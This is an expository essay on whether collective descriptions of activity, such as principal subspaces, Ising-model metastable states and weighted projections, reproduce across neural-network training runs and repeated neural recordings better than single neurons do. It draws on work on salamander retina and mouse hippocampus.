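# Are collective modes of neural activity more reproducible across training runs than single neurons?

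## Neurons, subspaces and repeated training runs

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer has a fixed number of units, also called neurons, and each unit outputs one number, its activity, for every input. A layer's activation vector is the list of these numbers for one input. A layer of 768 units therefore maps every input to a point in a 768-dimensional space, with one coordinate axis per unit.

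Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. The seed usually also sets the order of the training examples. Two networks with the same design, trained on the same data with different seeds, will perform about equally well, but unit 17 in one will usually do something different from unit 17 in the other. Descriptions of the whole population of units might be more reproducible. Neuroscientists who record many nerve cells at once often use such descriptions. One example is the Ising model, a probability distribution over on/off cells that physicists first used for magnets. A collective mode is any description of joint activity that uses fewer quantities than there are units.

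The simplest collective modes come from the covariance matrix. The activity of p units on n inputs forms a table X with n rows and p columns. Once each column's mean is subtracted, the covariance of two units is the average product of their entries, which is positive when the units tend to rise and fall together. The eigenvectors of the p-by-p covariance matrix are the principal components. The first is the direction in which the activation vectors vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. The first k principal components span a subspace, the set of all their weighted sums.

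Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes internally, have often preferred to name single units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of curve detectors, units in image classifiers that respond to curves. Such a name is much more useful if it still applies after retraining. Otherwise, anyone who has listed units to watch or switch off has to start again with every new version of the network. One of the paper's working definitions of a feature includes recurrence, describing a feature as a property of the input that any sufficiently large network will reliably represent with a dedicated unit.

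They also observe that clean units of this kind seem rare in large language models. They attribute this to superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. Many researchers therefore label directions instead of single units. They find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

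Sparse autoencoders also start from random seeds, so "retraining" can mean two things. A network run is one complete training of the network itself. A dictionary run is one training of a sparse autoencoder on a fixed, already trained network. Two dictionary runs on one network describe the same activation vectors in the same coordinates, so any disagreement between them comes from the dictionary method. Two network runs have no coordinates in common, so comparing them first requires an alignment, a map fitted to match one set of activations to the other. Features that recur across dictionary runs may still be missing from a retrained network.

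### Why the axes can differ while the subspace agrees

A linear autoencoder is simple enough to solve on paper. It compresses a vector x of d numbers to k numbers z = Wx with an encoder matrix W, and reconstructs x as Vz with a decoder matrix V. The k entries of z are the hidden units. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and VWx.

Suppose we replace W by AW and V by VA⁻¹, where A is any invertible k-by-k matrix. The hidden units change from z to Az, which may look nothing like z, but the output stays the same because (VA⁻¹)(AW)x = VWx. The reconstruction error is therefore the same for both versions, however much data is used.

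The data do determine the product VW. By Eckart and Young's 1936 theorem, the best product of rank k is the orthogonal projector P = UUᵀ, where the columns of U are the first k principal components of the centered data. The subspace these components span is unique only if the k-th and the next component differ in variance. When they do, every optimum has the form W = AUᵀ and V = UA⁻¹ for some invertible A, and every optimum has the same P. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) note in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that the network learns the subspace but cannot learn the principal directions themselves.

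Kunin and colleagues also show that weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, reduces the freedom from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections. These preserve distances, so the representations of any two inputs are the same distance apart in every optimal run, although the individual units still differ between runs.

Two units and four inputs are enough to see this. Suppose run B is run A turned by 45 degrees, so that its first unit is (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and its second is (a₂ − a₁)/√2:

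| Input | Units in run A | Units in run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (−0.71, −0.71) |

In a simple example, inputs 1 and 2 differ in color, and inputs 3 and 4 differ in shape. Run A has a color unit and a shape unit, while both units in run B respond to all four inputs. No unit in run B has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in run A. But in both runs, the distance is 2 between inputs 1 and 2 and 1.41 between inputs 1 and 3, and the two units in run A span the same plane as the two in run B.

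The mismatch gets worse with more units. After a random rotation of 768 uncorrelated units of equal variance, an original unit correlates at only about 0.11 with its best match among the rotated units.

### What a nonlinearity changes

Most networks are not linear. After computing the weighted sums, a layer usually applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. A popular choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Because the function acts on each unit separately, the result depends on the choice of axes. For example, if two inputs have weighted sums (1, −1) and (−1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 0), which are still different. Rotating the sums by 45 degrees first gives (0, −1.41) and (−1.41, 0). ReLU turns both of these into (0, 0), so no later weights can recover the difference. Swapping the two units, in contrast, leaves the network's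 output unchanged if the next layer's weights are swapped to match.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) work out, for each nonlinearity, which linear maps applied before it can be undone by a linear map after it. With no nonlinearity, every invertible map can be undone. With the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, only reorderings of the units can be. With ReLU, each unit can also be rescaled by a positive factor. According to *Relative Representations* (2024), GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, also allows nothing beyond reordering and rescaling.

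Godfrey and colleagues tested the prediction on a five-layer image classifier. They transformed one layer's weighted sums, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy recovered much better after a random permutation with rescaling than after a random rotation.

Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture makes the unit axes special. The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum that its layers read from and write to, has no privileged basis, and they see no reason to expect its axes to differ from other directions. They use the word "neuron" only where the axes are privileged.

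Two ReLU networks trained from different seeds need not contain the same units in a different order. Units can be reordered and rescaled without changing a network's output, but two runs can also differ in ways that do change it, or reach different solutions altogether. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another, allowing only a permutation and rescaling in between. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percent, a surprisingly small drop. But a full linear map did clearly better, so the units of one run were not just a reordering of the other's.

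Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, tested whether the axes of two runs agree more than arbitrary axes would. They matched the units of image classifiers trained from different seeds, then gradually rotated one network's activations toward a random basis. The average correlation between matched units fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers. Single units therefore agreed more across runs than the random-rotation baseline, which is the agreement that remained at the end of the rotation. This suggests that units in these networks are partly reproducible, but how reproducible they are in language models is an empirical question.

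### Measures of agreement

Best-match correlation compares single units. It pairs each unit in one run with the unit in the other run whose activity correlates with it most strongly across the same inputs, then averages these correlations. Khosla and Williams point out that this can make a wide layer look similar to layers that have nothing in common with each other. For example, if two layers of three units each are unrelated and a third layer of six units contains copies of both, each small layer scores 1 against the large layer but 0 against the other small one. One-to-one matching, which uses each unit only once, avoids this problem but needs layers of equal size. The soft matching that Khosla and Williams propose extends it to layers of unequal size, and gives a score of 0.5 between the large layer and each small one in this example.

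Subspace overlap compares two k-dimensional subspaces of the same d-dimensional space. If P and P′ are the projectors onto them, the overlap is tr(PP′)/k, the average squared cosine of the principal angles between the subspaces. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, explain that if both subspaces are spanned by axes from one common set, tr(PP′) is the number of axes they share. The measure requires common coordinates, which exist for two dictionary runs and for two linear autoencoders, whose subspaces both lie in the input space, but not for the hidden layers of two network runs.

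Orthogonal Procrustes alignment centers both activity tables, X and Y, scales them to equal total size, and finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings YQ as close as possible to X. The remaining distance is the Procrustes distance.

Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of units in each run such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Its usual summary, the mean squared canonical correlation, is a subspace overlap in the n-dimensional space with one axis per input. Applying any invertible linear map to either run leaves this summary unchanged.

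Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the two runs' tables of similarities between inputs. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two tables after centering. Linear CKA equals ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotations and overall changes of scale do not affect it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA for comparing networks and showed that it resembles canonical correlation with each principal component weighted by its variance. Without that weighting, canonical correlation counts a component with a thousandth of the leading component's variance as heavily as the leading one.

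Weighting components by size affects how well a measure matches layers across runs. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different seeds and, for each layer, looked for the most similar layer in another network. CKA, which gives large components more weight, picked the corresponding layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 10.6 percent for mean squared canonical correlation, which counts every component equally. They also plotted the test images along the first two principal components of one layer in two runs, and the plots looked alike. Large components therefore seem to recur in such networks, and small ones obscure them when every component counts equally.

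The two-unit example shows which changes leave each measure unaffected. The last row shows the rotated run with the activity of its first unit tripled, a change that the linear autoencoder permits without weight decay.

| Run B compared with run A | Best-match correlation | Procrustes distance | Linear CKA | Mean squared canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units swapped | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
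| Turned by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Turned, first unit tripled | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 1 |

Researchers disagree about which transformations a similarity measure should ignore. Kornblith and colleagues argue for ignoring rotations, partly because the usual random starting weights favor no direction. Khosla and Williams reply that such arguments overlook the nonlinearity, which acts along the unit axes and may pull training toward them. On that view, a score of 1 for the rotated run hides whether single neurons were reproduced, which is the question here.

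### Weaker criteria are easier to meet

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines "weaker" precisely. A criterion is a test that accepts or rejects a pair of representations, and one criterion is weaker than another if it accepts every pair the other accepts, and others too. The paper orders the criteria that depend only on the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between the activation vectors of every two inputs. The strongest requires agreement on all distances between inputs. The next requires agreement only up to a common scale factor, which is equivalent to a linear CKA of exactly 1. A weaker one requires agreement on the order of all distances from shortest to longest, and a still weaker one requires agreement on which inputs are each input's nearest neighbors. The ordering also branches, because the order of all distances determines both the neighbor sets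 and the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs, but neither of these determines the other.

A rotation leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so this ordering does not include the matching of single units. Matching can be added as the strongest condition. If the units of two runs have identical values after a reordering, all distances agree too, but the rotated run in the table shows that the converse is false. Perfect correlation between matched units does not guarantee equal distances, because it ignores the scale of each unit. At the weak end of the ordering, runs with a CKA of 1 also share the projector onto the column space of the Gram matrix, but the tripled run shares that projector and has a CKA below 1.

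When the tests require exact agreement, every pair of runs that passes a stronger test also passes a weaker one, whatever the networks are like. Subspaces may therefore recur in more pairs of runs than units do only because the subspace test is weaker. This ordering can fail once each test has its own tolerance, because a loose threshold for units can be easier to meet than a tight one for CKA.

Separately trained linear autoencoders can reliably agree on the projector even when they don't agree on CKA. Shi and colleagues trained many copies by gradient descent, each on its own sample, and counted a pair as agreeing on CKA if its score was at least 0.99. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, 0 of 48 pairs agreed on CKA at any finite sample size, and 0 of 500 agreed in the limit of infinite data. These runs still reliably agreed on the projector when trained on 4,096 or more inputs.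 With weight decay, runs at those sizes also reliably agreed on CKA.

Real networks only partly followed this pattern. Shi and colleagues predicted that in image classifiers with a linear final stage, trained without weight decay, the coordinates feeding that stage would not reliably agree on nearest neighbors. But with 250,000 training images, the coordinates agreed in all 96 pairs. Training evidently produces only some of the solutions that the algebra allows.

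### Chance levels

A subspace score also needs a chance level, which for subspace overlap is k/d. A random k-dimensional subspace is equally likely to have any orientation, so its projector P′ is on average a multiple of the identity matrix. Since the trace of P′ is k, that multiple is k/d. The average of tr(PP′) is therefore k²/d, and dividing by k gives the average overlap.

That is about 0.01 for k = 8 and d = 768, the width of the residual stream in the small version of the language model GPT-2. It is 0.5 for k = 384. At k = 768 any two subspaces agree perfectly, because each is the whole space.

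Other similarity measures have different chance levels. With 768 units and 1,000 inputs, the mean squared canonical correlation between two unrelated runs is about 0.77, and it generally reaches 1 when there are at least as many units as inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, the expected CKA for randomly mispaired inputs increases with the effective number of dimensions of each representation and decreases with the number of inputs. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports baselines for low-dimensional subspaces in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. Random subspaces had an average angle of 88.7 degrees, almost perpendicular, but activations projected onto a random subspace still had a CKA of up to about 0.2 with the projection under study.

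One common correction subtracts the chance level from the overlap and divides the result by one minus the chance level. An overlap of 0.6 at k = 384 then becomes 0.20, and an overlap of 0.3 at k = 8 becomes 0.29, so ranking the two by raw overlap gives the wrong order.

Even this can make a result look stronger than it is, because random directions are a very weak baseline. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space that capture a language model's persona in domains such as medicine and code. Their average overlap was 0.513, about 657 times chance, but subspaces for writing style, treated in the same way, overlapped at 0.801.

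## Salamander retina: an Ising model and its collective states

Much of the interest in Ising models of recorded neurons began with the salamander retina. Experimenters place the isolated retina on an array of electrodes, project movies onto it, and record spikes, the brief electrical pulses of the ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain. They can play the same movie hundreds of times to see which descriptions of the population recur from one showing to the next. The collective modes in this section are metastable states of a fitted Ising model, not principal components.

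### From spikes to an Ising model

The first step is to cut the recording into 20-millisecond windows. For each window, rᵢ is 1 if cell i fired at least once and 0 if it stayed silent. A pattern r lists these values for all N cells, so there are 2ᴺ possible patterns, which is 1,024 for ten cells and about a trillion for 40. An hour of recording has only 180,000 windows, far too few to measure the probability of each 40-cell pattern by counting.

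An hour is enough, though, to measure the averages mᵢ, the probability that cell i fires in a window, and cᵢⱼ, the probability that cells i and j both fire. Many probability distributions P(r) match these averages. The maximum-entropy model is the matching distribution with the largest entropy, S = −Σ P(r) ln P(r), where the sum runs over all patterns. Entropy is largest when all patterns are equally likely, so this choice adds no structure beyond what the averages require.

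Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for maximizing under constraints, give the solution. Each constraint gets its own multiplier: α for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, hᵢ for each mean and Jᵢⱼ for each pair. The quantity to maximize is then

L = −Σ P(r) ln P(r) + α(Σ P(r) − 1) + Σᵢ hᵢ(Σ P(r)rᵢ − mᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ(Σ P(r)rᵢrⱼ − cᵢⱼ),

where Σᵢⱼ counts each pair of cells once. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(r) to zero gives

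−ln P(r) − 1 + α + Σᵢ hᵢrᵢ + Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼrᵢrⱼ = 0.

Solving for P(r) gives the Ising model:

P(r) = e^(−E(r)) / Z, with E(r) = −Σᵢ hᵢrᵢ − Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼrᵢrⱼ.

Physicists call E the energy, and patterns with lower energy are more probable. The partition function Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all 2ᴺ patterns, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The field hᵢ is the log odds that cell i fires when every other cell is silent, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ is how much these log odds rise when cell j fires. Only one distribution of this form matches the measured averages, but finding its parameters is hard for large N because Z has so many terms. Researchers therefore simulate the model and adjust the fields and couplings until its averages match the measured ones.

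Two cells can be solved by hand. Suppose each fires in 10 percent of windows and both fire together in 3 percent:

| Cell 1, cell 2 | Probability | If the cells were independent | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 2.47 |
| 0, 1 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 2.47 |
| 1, 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.32 |

The silent pattern always has energy 0 and here has probability 0.83, so Z = 1/0.83. The probability that a given cell fires alone is eʰ/Z = 0.07, which gives h = ln(0.07/0.83) ≈ −2.47. The probability that both cells fire is e^(2h+J)/Z = 0.03, which gives J = ln(0.03 × 0.83 / 0.07²) ≈ 1.63. A cell in this pair fires 7.8 percent of the time when its partner is silent and 30 percent of the time when its partner fires.

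With two cells, the model always fits exactly, because it has three parameters and the probabilities of the four firing patterns, which must sum to one, leave only three free numbers. With three cells, there are six parameters and seven free numbers, so the model makes a testable prediction of how often all three fire together. With ten cells, 55 parameters must account for 1,023 free numbers.

Many papers write −1 instead of 0 for silence. This changes the parameters but not the distribution. In the example, J becomes 0.41 and h becomes −0.83. Comparing fitted fields and couplings between recordings, or between networks, requires using the same convention for both.

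### Groups of ten cells

*Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (Schneidman, Berry and colleagues, 2006) reports recordings from 40 ganglion cells of the salamander retina during natural movies. The correlations between cells were weak, with 90 percent of the coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1. Treating the cells as independent is accurate to within a few percent for most pairs, but badly wrong for the whole population. Ten of the 40 cells fired in the same time window several times a minute, whereas independent cells with the same firing rates would do so about once every three weeks.

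They then fitted the pairwise model to 250 groups of ten cells, which are small enough to measure every pattern's probability directly. The total correlation is S₁ − S, where S₁ is the entropy of a model with independent cells and S is the entropy of the data. The pairwise model has entropy S₂ and captures a share (S₁ − S₂)/(S₁ − S) of the total correlation, which was about 90 percent. Results were similar in guinea pig retinas, and the share was above 95 percent in cultured cortical neurons.

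Schneidman and colleagues tested whether the cells are correlated only because they respond to the same movie. They used a model that gives each cell its own firing rate at every moment of the movie but otherwise treats the cells as independent. This model captured less of the correlation than the pairwise model in 232 of the 250 groups, although it had about 10,000 parameters and the pairwise model had 55.

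The couplings also differ from the correlations. In one group, two cells had almost no coupling (−0.02 in the −1/+1 convention) but a correlation of 0.11, because both were strongly coupled to a third cell. Another pair had a coupling of 0.13 but no clear correlation, because a third cell had opposite effects on them. A coupling is a statistical quantity and need not correspond to a physical connection between two cells.

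### The small-population objection

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, argued that a pairwise model is almost guaranteed to score well on a small group of rarely firing cells. If each of N cells fires in a window with average probability p, then Np cells are active on average. When Np is far below 1, most windows contain no spikes, some contain one, a few contain two, and almost none contain three. The means and pair frequencies then determine nearly all of the distribution, however the cells interact.

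Roudi and colleagues calculate that, for small Np, the total correlation grows like N(N−1)p², while the part that the pairwise model misses grows like N(N−1)(N−2)p³. The missed share is therefore proportional to (N−2)p. It starts near zero and rises linearly with N for any true distribution, so we can't infer from a low value at small N what happens at large N. Finding that out requires populations well above N = 1/p. They estimate that Np was about 0.35 in the ten-cell groups.

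They checked the formula on synthetic data from distributions with built-in interactions among three cells. With p = 0.024, it was almost exact up to ten cells. Shorter time windows would lower p and make the pairwise model look even better, but neighboring windows would then be strongly correlated, and the model leaves out correlations across time.

Roudi and colleagues also showed how to recognize this regime. When firing is rare enough, each coupling is close to ln(cᵢⱼ/(mᵢmⱼ)), which can be computed from that pair's data without fitting a model. In the two-cell example, this approximation gives ln 3 ≈ 1.10 instead of the correct 1.63, so it is already inaccurate when cells fire in 10 percent of windows. If the couplings fitted to real data match the approximation, the model adds very little to the pair correlations.

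Tkačik, Schneidman and colleagues (2009), in *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons*, applied this test to the 40-cell recording. In groups of ten cells, a model with shortcut couplings had about 100 times the error of the properly fitted model, so the fitted couplings were not just the pair correlations restated. They also found that sparse firing helps the pairwise model. Interactions among three or more cells may not be small, but they rarely come into play when few cells fire. The error comparison counters the claim that the model is trivial in small groups, but it does not show that the model will work in large ones.

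### From 40 to 120 cells

Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014) used a denser electrode array in *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*. They selected 160 ganglion cells from a patch of salamander retina that contains about 200, and played a 19-second movie of fish and water plants 297 times. They fitted models to randomly chosen groups of 10 to 120 cells, using 30 groups of each size. To check for overfitting, they fitted the models to responses from about 90 percent of the showings and found that responses from the remaining showings were just as probable under the models.

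The average cell fired in 3.1 percent of windows, which puts the crossover 1/p at about 32 cells. A group of 120 has 3.7 active cells in an average window, so it lies well outside the range where the pairwise model is guaranteed to succeed. The model did begin to fail beyond the crossover. At 40 cells it gave the wrong probabilities for the rare windows in which many cells fire at once. At 100 cells its probability for complete silence was off by a factor of nearly three, compared with about 20 for a model with independent cells.

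Adding every three-cell correlation would require 161,700 more parameters for 100 cells. Tkačik and colleagues instead added one term that depends only on K, the number of cells that fire in a window:

E(r) = −Σᵢ hᵢrᵢ − Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼrᵢrⱼ − V(K).

They chose V so that the model matches the measured probability of each K from 0 to N. This adds only about N parameters to the roughly N²/2 in the pairwise model. V might reflect inhibitory cells that regulate the activity of the whole patch, but the fit does not depend on this interpretation.

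The extra term improved predictions of quantities that the fit had not used. The average error for three-cell correlations fell by about half, even though V contains no information about which cells fire. The extended model also better predicted the probability that two randomly chosen moments show exactly the same pattern. For groups of 120 cells, its error was 0.3 percent, compared with 88 percent for the pairwise model.

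The objection was therefore partly right. The pairwise model worked less well with 100 cells than with ten, and it began to fail near the predicted crossover. But a small extension fixed most of the errors, even though nothing guarantees a good fit in that range.

A good fit does not necessarily mean that the retina is organized in a special way. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) reports that pairwise models also approximate strongly coupled random networks surprisingly well. To explain this, it proposes that pairwise models tend to work whenever interactions are strong, in both biological and non-biological systems.

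### Predicting one cell from the rest

The fitted model also gives the probability that one cell fires given the activity of all the others. Without V, the log odds of firing are hᵢ plus the cell's couplings to the active cells. V adds V(K+1) − V(K) to the log odds, where K is now the number of other cells that fire. In the two-cell example, an active partner gives log odds of −2.47 + 1.63 = −0.84, which corresponds to the 30 percent probability found above.

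Tkačik and colleagues used the model to predict each cell's firing rate during the movie from the activity of the other cells alone. With 120 cells, the correlation between predicted and measured rates averaged about 0.8. Like the real responses, the predicted rates stayed near zero for long stretches and rose in short bursts at the right moments. The predictions were still improving slowly as the number of cells reached about 100.

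A cell's activity is thus largely redundant with that of its neighbors, and much of the population's information would survive the loss of any one cell. A description of the population could therefore plausibly stay the same while single cells change, although nobody changed the cells in this experiment.

### Metastable states

The energy function can also be used to group patterns. A metastable state is a pattern that becomes less probable if any one cell is switched on or off. To find these states, Tkačik and colleagues started from each recorded pattern and went through the cells in a fixed order, switching a cell whenever this lowered the energy, until no switch lowered it further. All the patterns that end at the same metastable state form its basin.

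In the two-cell example, only silence is metastable. The pattern with both cells active has probability 0.03, and switching off either cell leads to a pattern with probability 0.07. If the cells instead fired together with probability 0.06 and each fired alone with probability 0.04, each would still fire in 10 percent of windows, but joint firing would be more probable than either cell firing alone. Joint firing would then be a second metastable state, even though silence would be far more common, with probability 0.86.

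The same example shows a weakness of the procedure. The order in which it switches cells can change the basins and the set of states that a search finds, though not whether a pattern is metastable. Switching cell 1 first takes the pattern (1, 0) to silence and (0, 1) to joint firing. The two patterns are mirror images with equal probability, and they land in different basins only because cell 1 comes first.

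In the retina, the smallest groups of cells had only the silent state. More states appeared above about 30 cells, and their number grew faster than the number of cells, with no sign of leveling off at 120. Frustration is one reason to expect many states. Three cells are frustrated when no pattern of activity can satisfy all their couplings at once. For example, cell A may tend to fire with B, and B with C, while A and C tend not to fire together. About 48 percent of interacting triplets were frustrated. Patterns in the same basin resembled each other much more than patterns in different basins.

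These metastable states are very different from a few leading principal components. Tkačik and colleagues found that principal component analysis did not reduce the dimensionality of this recording much. If a population visits many separate patterns that together spread over most of the activity space, a low-dimensional subspace would miss the structure that the metastable states capture.

### Do the same states return?

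In the earlier 40-cell recording, Tkačik and colleagues found four metastable states besides silence. The retina entered the same states at the same points of a 26-second movie across 145 showings, even when the exact patterns varied substantially. In the larger 2014 recording, groups of 100 cells almost never responded identically to two showings, but the population returned to the same basin with very high probability. The fit had used no information about when in the movie each window occurred.

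Part of this agreement follows from the definitions. Two identical patterns always end in the same basin, so basins must recur at least as often as patterns do. Basins also match more often by chance. The population was in the silent basin about half of the time, so two randomly chosen moments would share that basin about a quarter of the time. The preprint of the study, *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013), reports only a 4.4 percent probability that the full 160-cell pattern was the same at two random moments. Silence does not explain all of the agreement, because when the population was in an active basin, it was usually the same one in every showing.

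This result compares basins with exact patterns of the whole population, not with single neurons. Single retinal cells also respond quite reproducibly to a repeated movie, but with 100 cells, a little noise in each is enough to make the joint pattern different almost every time. One could test whether coordination between cells matters by shuffling the order of the showings independently for each cell, which keeps each cell's typical response but removes any coordination within a showing. If the shuffled patterns returned to the same basins just as often, reproducible single cells would be enough to explain the result.

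Tkačik and colleagues also fitted separate models to 30 groups of 120 cells and found matching states and matching transitions out of silence. This is closer to comparing networks, because each group has its own model. But any two groups of 120 drawn from the same 160 cells share at least 80 cells, and 90 on average, so some agreement is inevitable.

It is also unclear how much the states depend on the form of the model. Checking them against the true energy landscape would require knowing the probability of every pattern, which is impossible with a recording of this size. In their 2009 paper, Tkačik and colleagues suggested a definition that needs no model but works only for common patterns. Under this definition, a state is a pattern that occurs often enough to count and is more frequent than every pattern that differs from it in one cell.

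The parameters are a poor basis for comparison. Adding a constant b to every field and subtracting bK from V(K) leaves every probability unchanged, just as a linear autoencoder's hidden units can change without affecting its output. Even in the plain pairwise model, the parameters depend on which cells are recorded. Tkačik and colleagues found that the couplings were almost the same in fits to 20 cells as in the fit to all 40, but the fields differed substantially. In the later study, they and their coauthors therefore treat the probability distribution as the result, not the individual parameters.

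Replaying a movie to one retina is like running one trained network repeatedly on the same inputs with some noise. The cells and their connections stay the same, apart from any drift over an hour or two, though recordings over days allow more time for change. A second animal would be closer to a second training run, because its ganglion cells share no numbering with the first animal's. The metastable states in these studies are lists of particular cells, so comparing them between animals would first require matching the cells.

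Larger populations make such fits harder. A pairwise model of 1,000 cells has 499,500 couplings, more than the 283,041 windows in the 2014 recording. Models of about a thousand neurons in the mouse hippocampus instead match the statistics of a few weighted sums of the cells' activity, called projections.

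## Mouse hippocampus: a thousand neurons described by a few projections

Much of the work on larger populations uses one recording of 1,485 neurons in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation. *Successes and failures of simple statistical physics models* (Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment. A mouse with its head held still runs on a floating ball, and the ball's rotation moves the mouse along a four-meter virtual track. The neurons carry a protein that glows when they are active. A microscope scans them 30 times a second for about 40 minutes, and the researchers mark each cell as active or silent in every frame.

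The collective modes in this section are projections, weighted sums of the cells' activity. Principal components are one kind of projection.

### Too many correlations for the data

The pairwise Ising model can still describe 100 of these cells if they are close together. Meshulam and colleagues compared groups of neighboring cells with groups scattered over an area about ten times as large, keeping mean activities and correlations similar. For the neighboring cells, the model predicted everything they tested to within measurement error, including some 160,000 three-cell correlations. For the scattered cells, it mispredicted how often more than three cells were active together. They found the same contrast in thirty pairs of groups from three mice. They attribute this to cells interacting mostly with others nearby, so a scattered sample leaves out most of the cells that its members interact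 with.

Fitting all 1,485 cells means estimating 1,101,870 couplings from only 70,200 frames, recorded over 39 minutes. This is the shortage of data mentioned above, and because successive frames are similar, there are even fewer independent samples than frames.

The model fails when a recording has no more frames than cells. The covariance matrix of N cells recorded over T frames has rank at most T − 1, so when T is no larger than N, some weighted sums of the cells have zero variance in the data, whatever the brain is doing. To match this, the model would need infinitely strong couplings that rule out any variation in those sums. Some recordings of mouse visual cortex cover about 10,000 cells at 1.5 frames per second, so collecting as many frames as cells takes almost two hours.

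Recording for longer helps only up to a point. The model assumes one fixed probability distribution, but daily rhythms, learning and drift change the activity within hours (Di Carlo, Mignacco and colleagues, 2025, *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons*).

### Choosing constraints by minimax entropy

The alternative is to match far fewer averages, perhaps one or two per cell. Each possible set of averages has its own maximum-entropy model, and the minimax entropy rule is to choose the set whose model has the lowest entropy.

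This choice also gives the model closest to the data, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P_data/P_model) over the data. In a maximum-entropy model, ln P_model is a constant plus a weighted sum of the matched quantities, so its average is the same in the data and in the model. The divergence therefore equals S_model − S_data. Nobody knows S_data for a thousand cells, but it is the same for every candidate model, so the one with the lowest entropy has the smallest divergence.

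Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax entropy*, trace the rule to work on image textures in the 1990s and illustrate it with three units that take the values +1 and −1. The true distribution is proportional to exp(3x₁x₂ − 2x₂x₃ + x₁x₃). Working out the entropies gives:

| Best choice of correlations to match | Entropy of the model, in bits |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 2.12 |
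| Units 1 and 2, units 2 and 3 | 1.640 |
| All three pairs | 1.637 |

Matching two well-chosen correlations leaves almost nothing for the third to add, but matching the two pairs that include unit 3 leaves 2.09 bits.

Searching over all sets of correlations is impossible for a large population, but Lynn, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity*, solved the problem for trees, which are networks of pairs without loops. On a tree, the drop in entropy is the sum of the mutual information of the linked pairs. Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one cell's state provides about the other's. The best tree can be built by starting with one cell and repeatedly adding the cell that shares the most information with any cell already in the tree. Each coupling can be calculated without simulation from its own pair's statistics,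 using the formula for two isolated cells.

For the 1,485 hippocampal cells, the best tree used 1,484 pairwise correlations, about 0.1 percent of the total. It lowered the entropy by 26.2 bits, or 14.4 percent of the entropy of independent cells. Fixing the states of 214 randomly chosen cells would lower it by the same amount. The reduction was over 50 times that from a random tree and over twice that from a tree linking physically close cells. A model this sparse works because information is spread very unevenly across pairs of cells. Only 9 percent of pairs shared a significant amount, and a few shared orders of magnitude more than average.

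The 14.4 percent is not comparable with the 90 percent that pairwise models achieved for ten retinal cells. The 90 percent was a share of the total correlation, which is unknown here because S_data is unknown. A better test is whether the tree predicts anything it was not fitted to. Lynn and colleagues found that it correctly predicted that 50 or more cells are active at once roughly a hundred or more times as often as they would be if cells were independent. But it underestimated weak and negative correlations, which the great majority of pairs have.

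Like trees, some networks with loops are solvable. Carcamo and Lynn (2024), in *Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops*, used such networks with about two correlations per cell. In 45 recordings of about 10,000 cells in mouse visual cortex, this lowered the entropy by 10.9 percent on average, compared with 0.5 percent for random networks of the same kind. The selected interactions overlapped significantly between visual stimulation and spontaneous activity. This is some evidence of reproducibility, but only for the same cells under different conditions.

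### Projections, hidden fields and Hopfield patterns

Di Carlo and colleagues match projections instead of pairs. The simplest projection gives every cell the same weight, which makes it the summed activity M = Σᵢ sᵢ. Here sᵢ is 1 when cell i is active and −1 when it is silent. The maximum-entropy model that matches the mean and variance of M has the energy

E(s) = −hM − (λ/2N)M².

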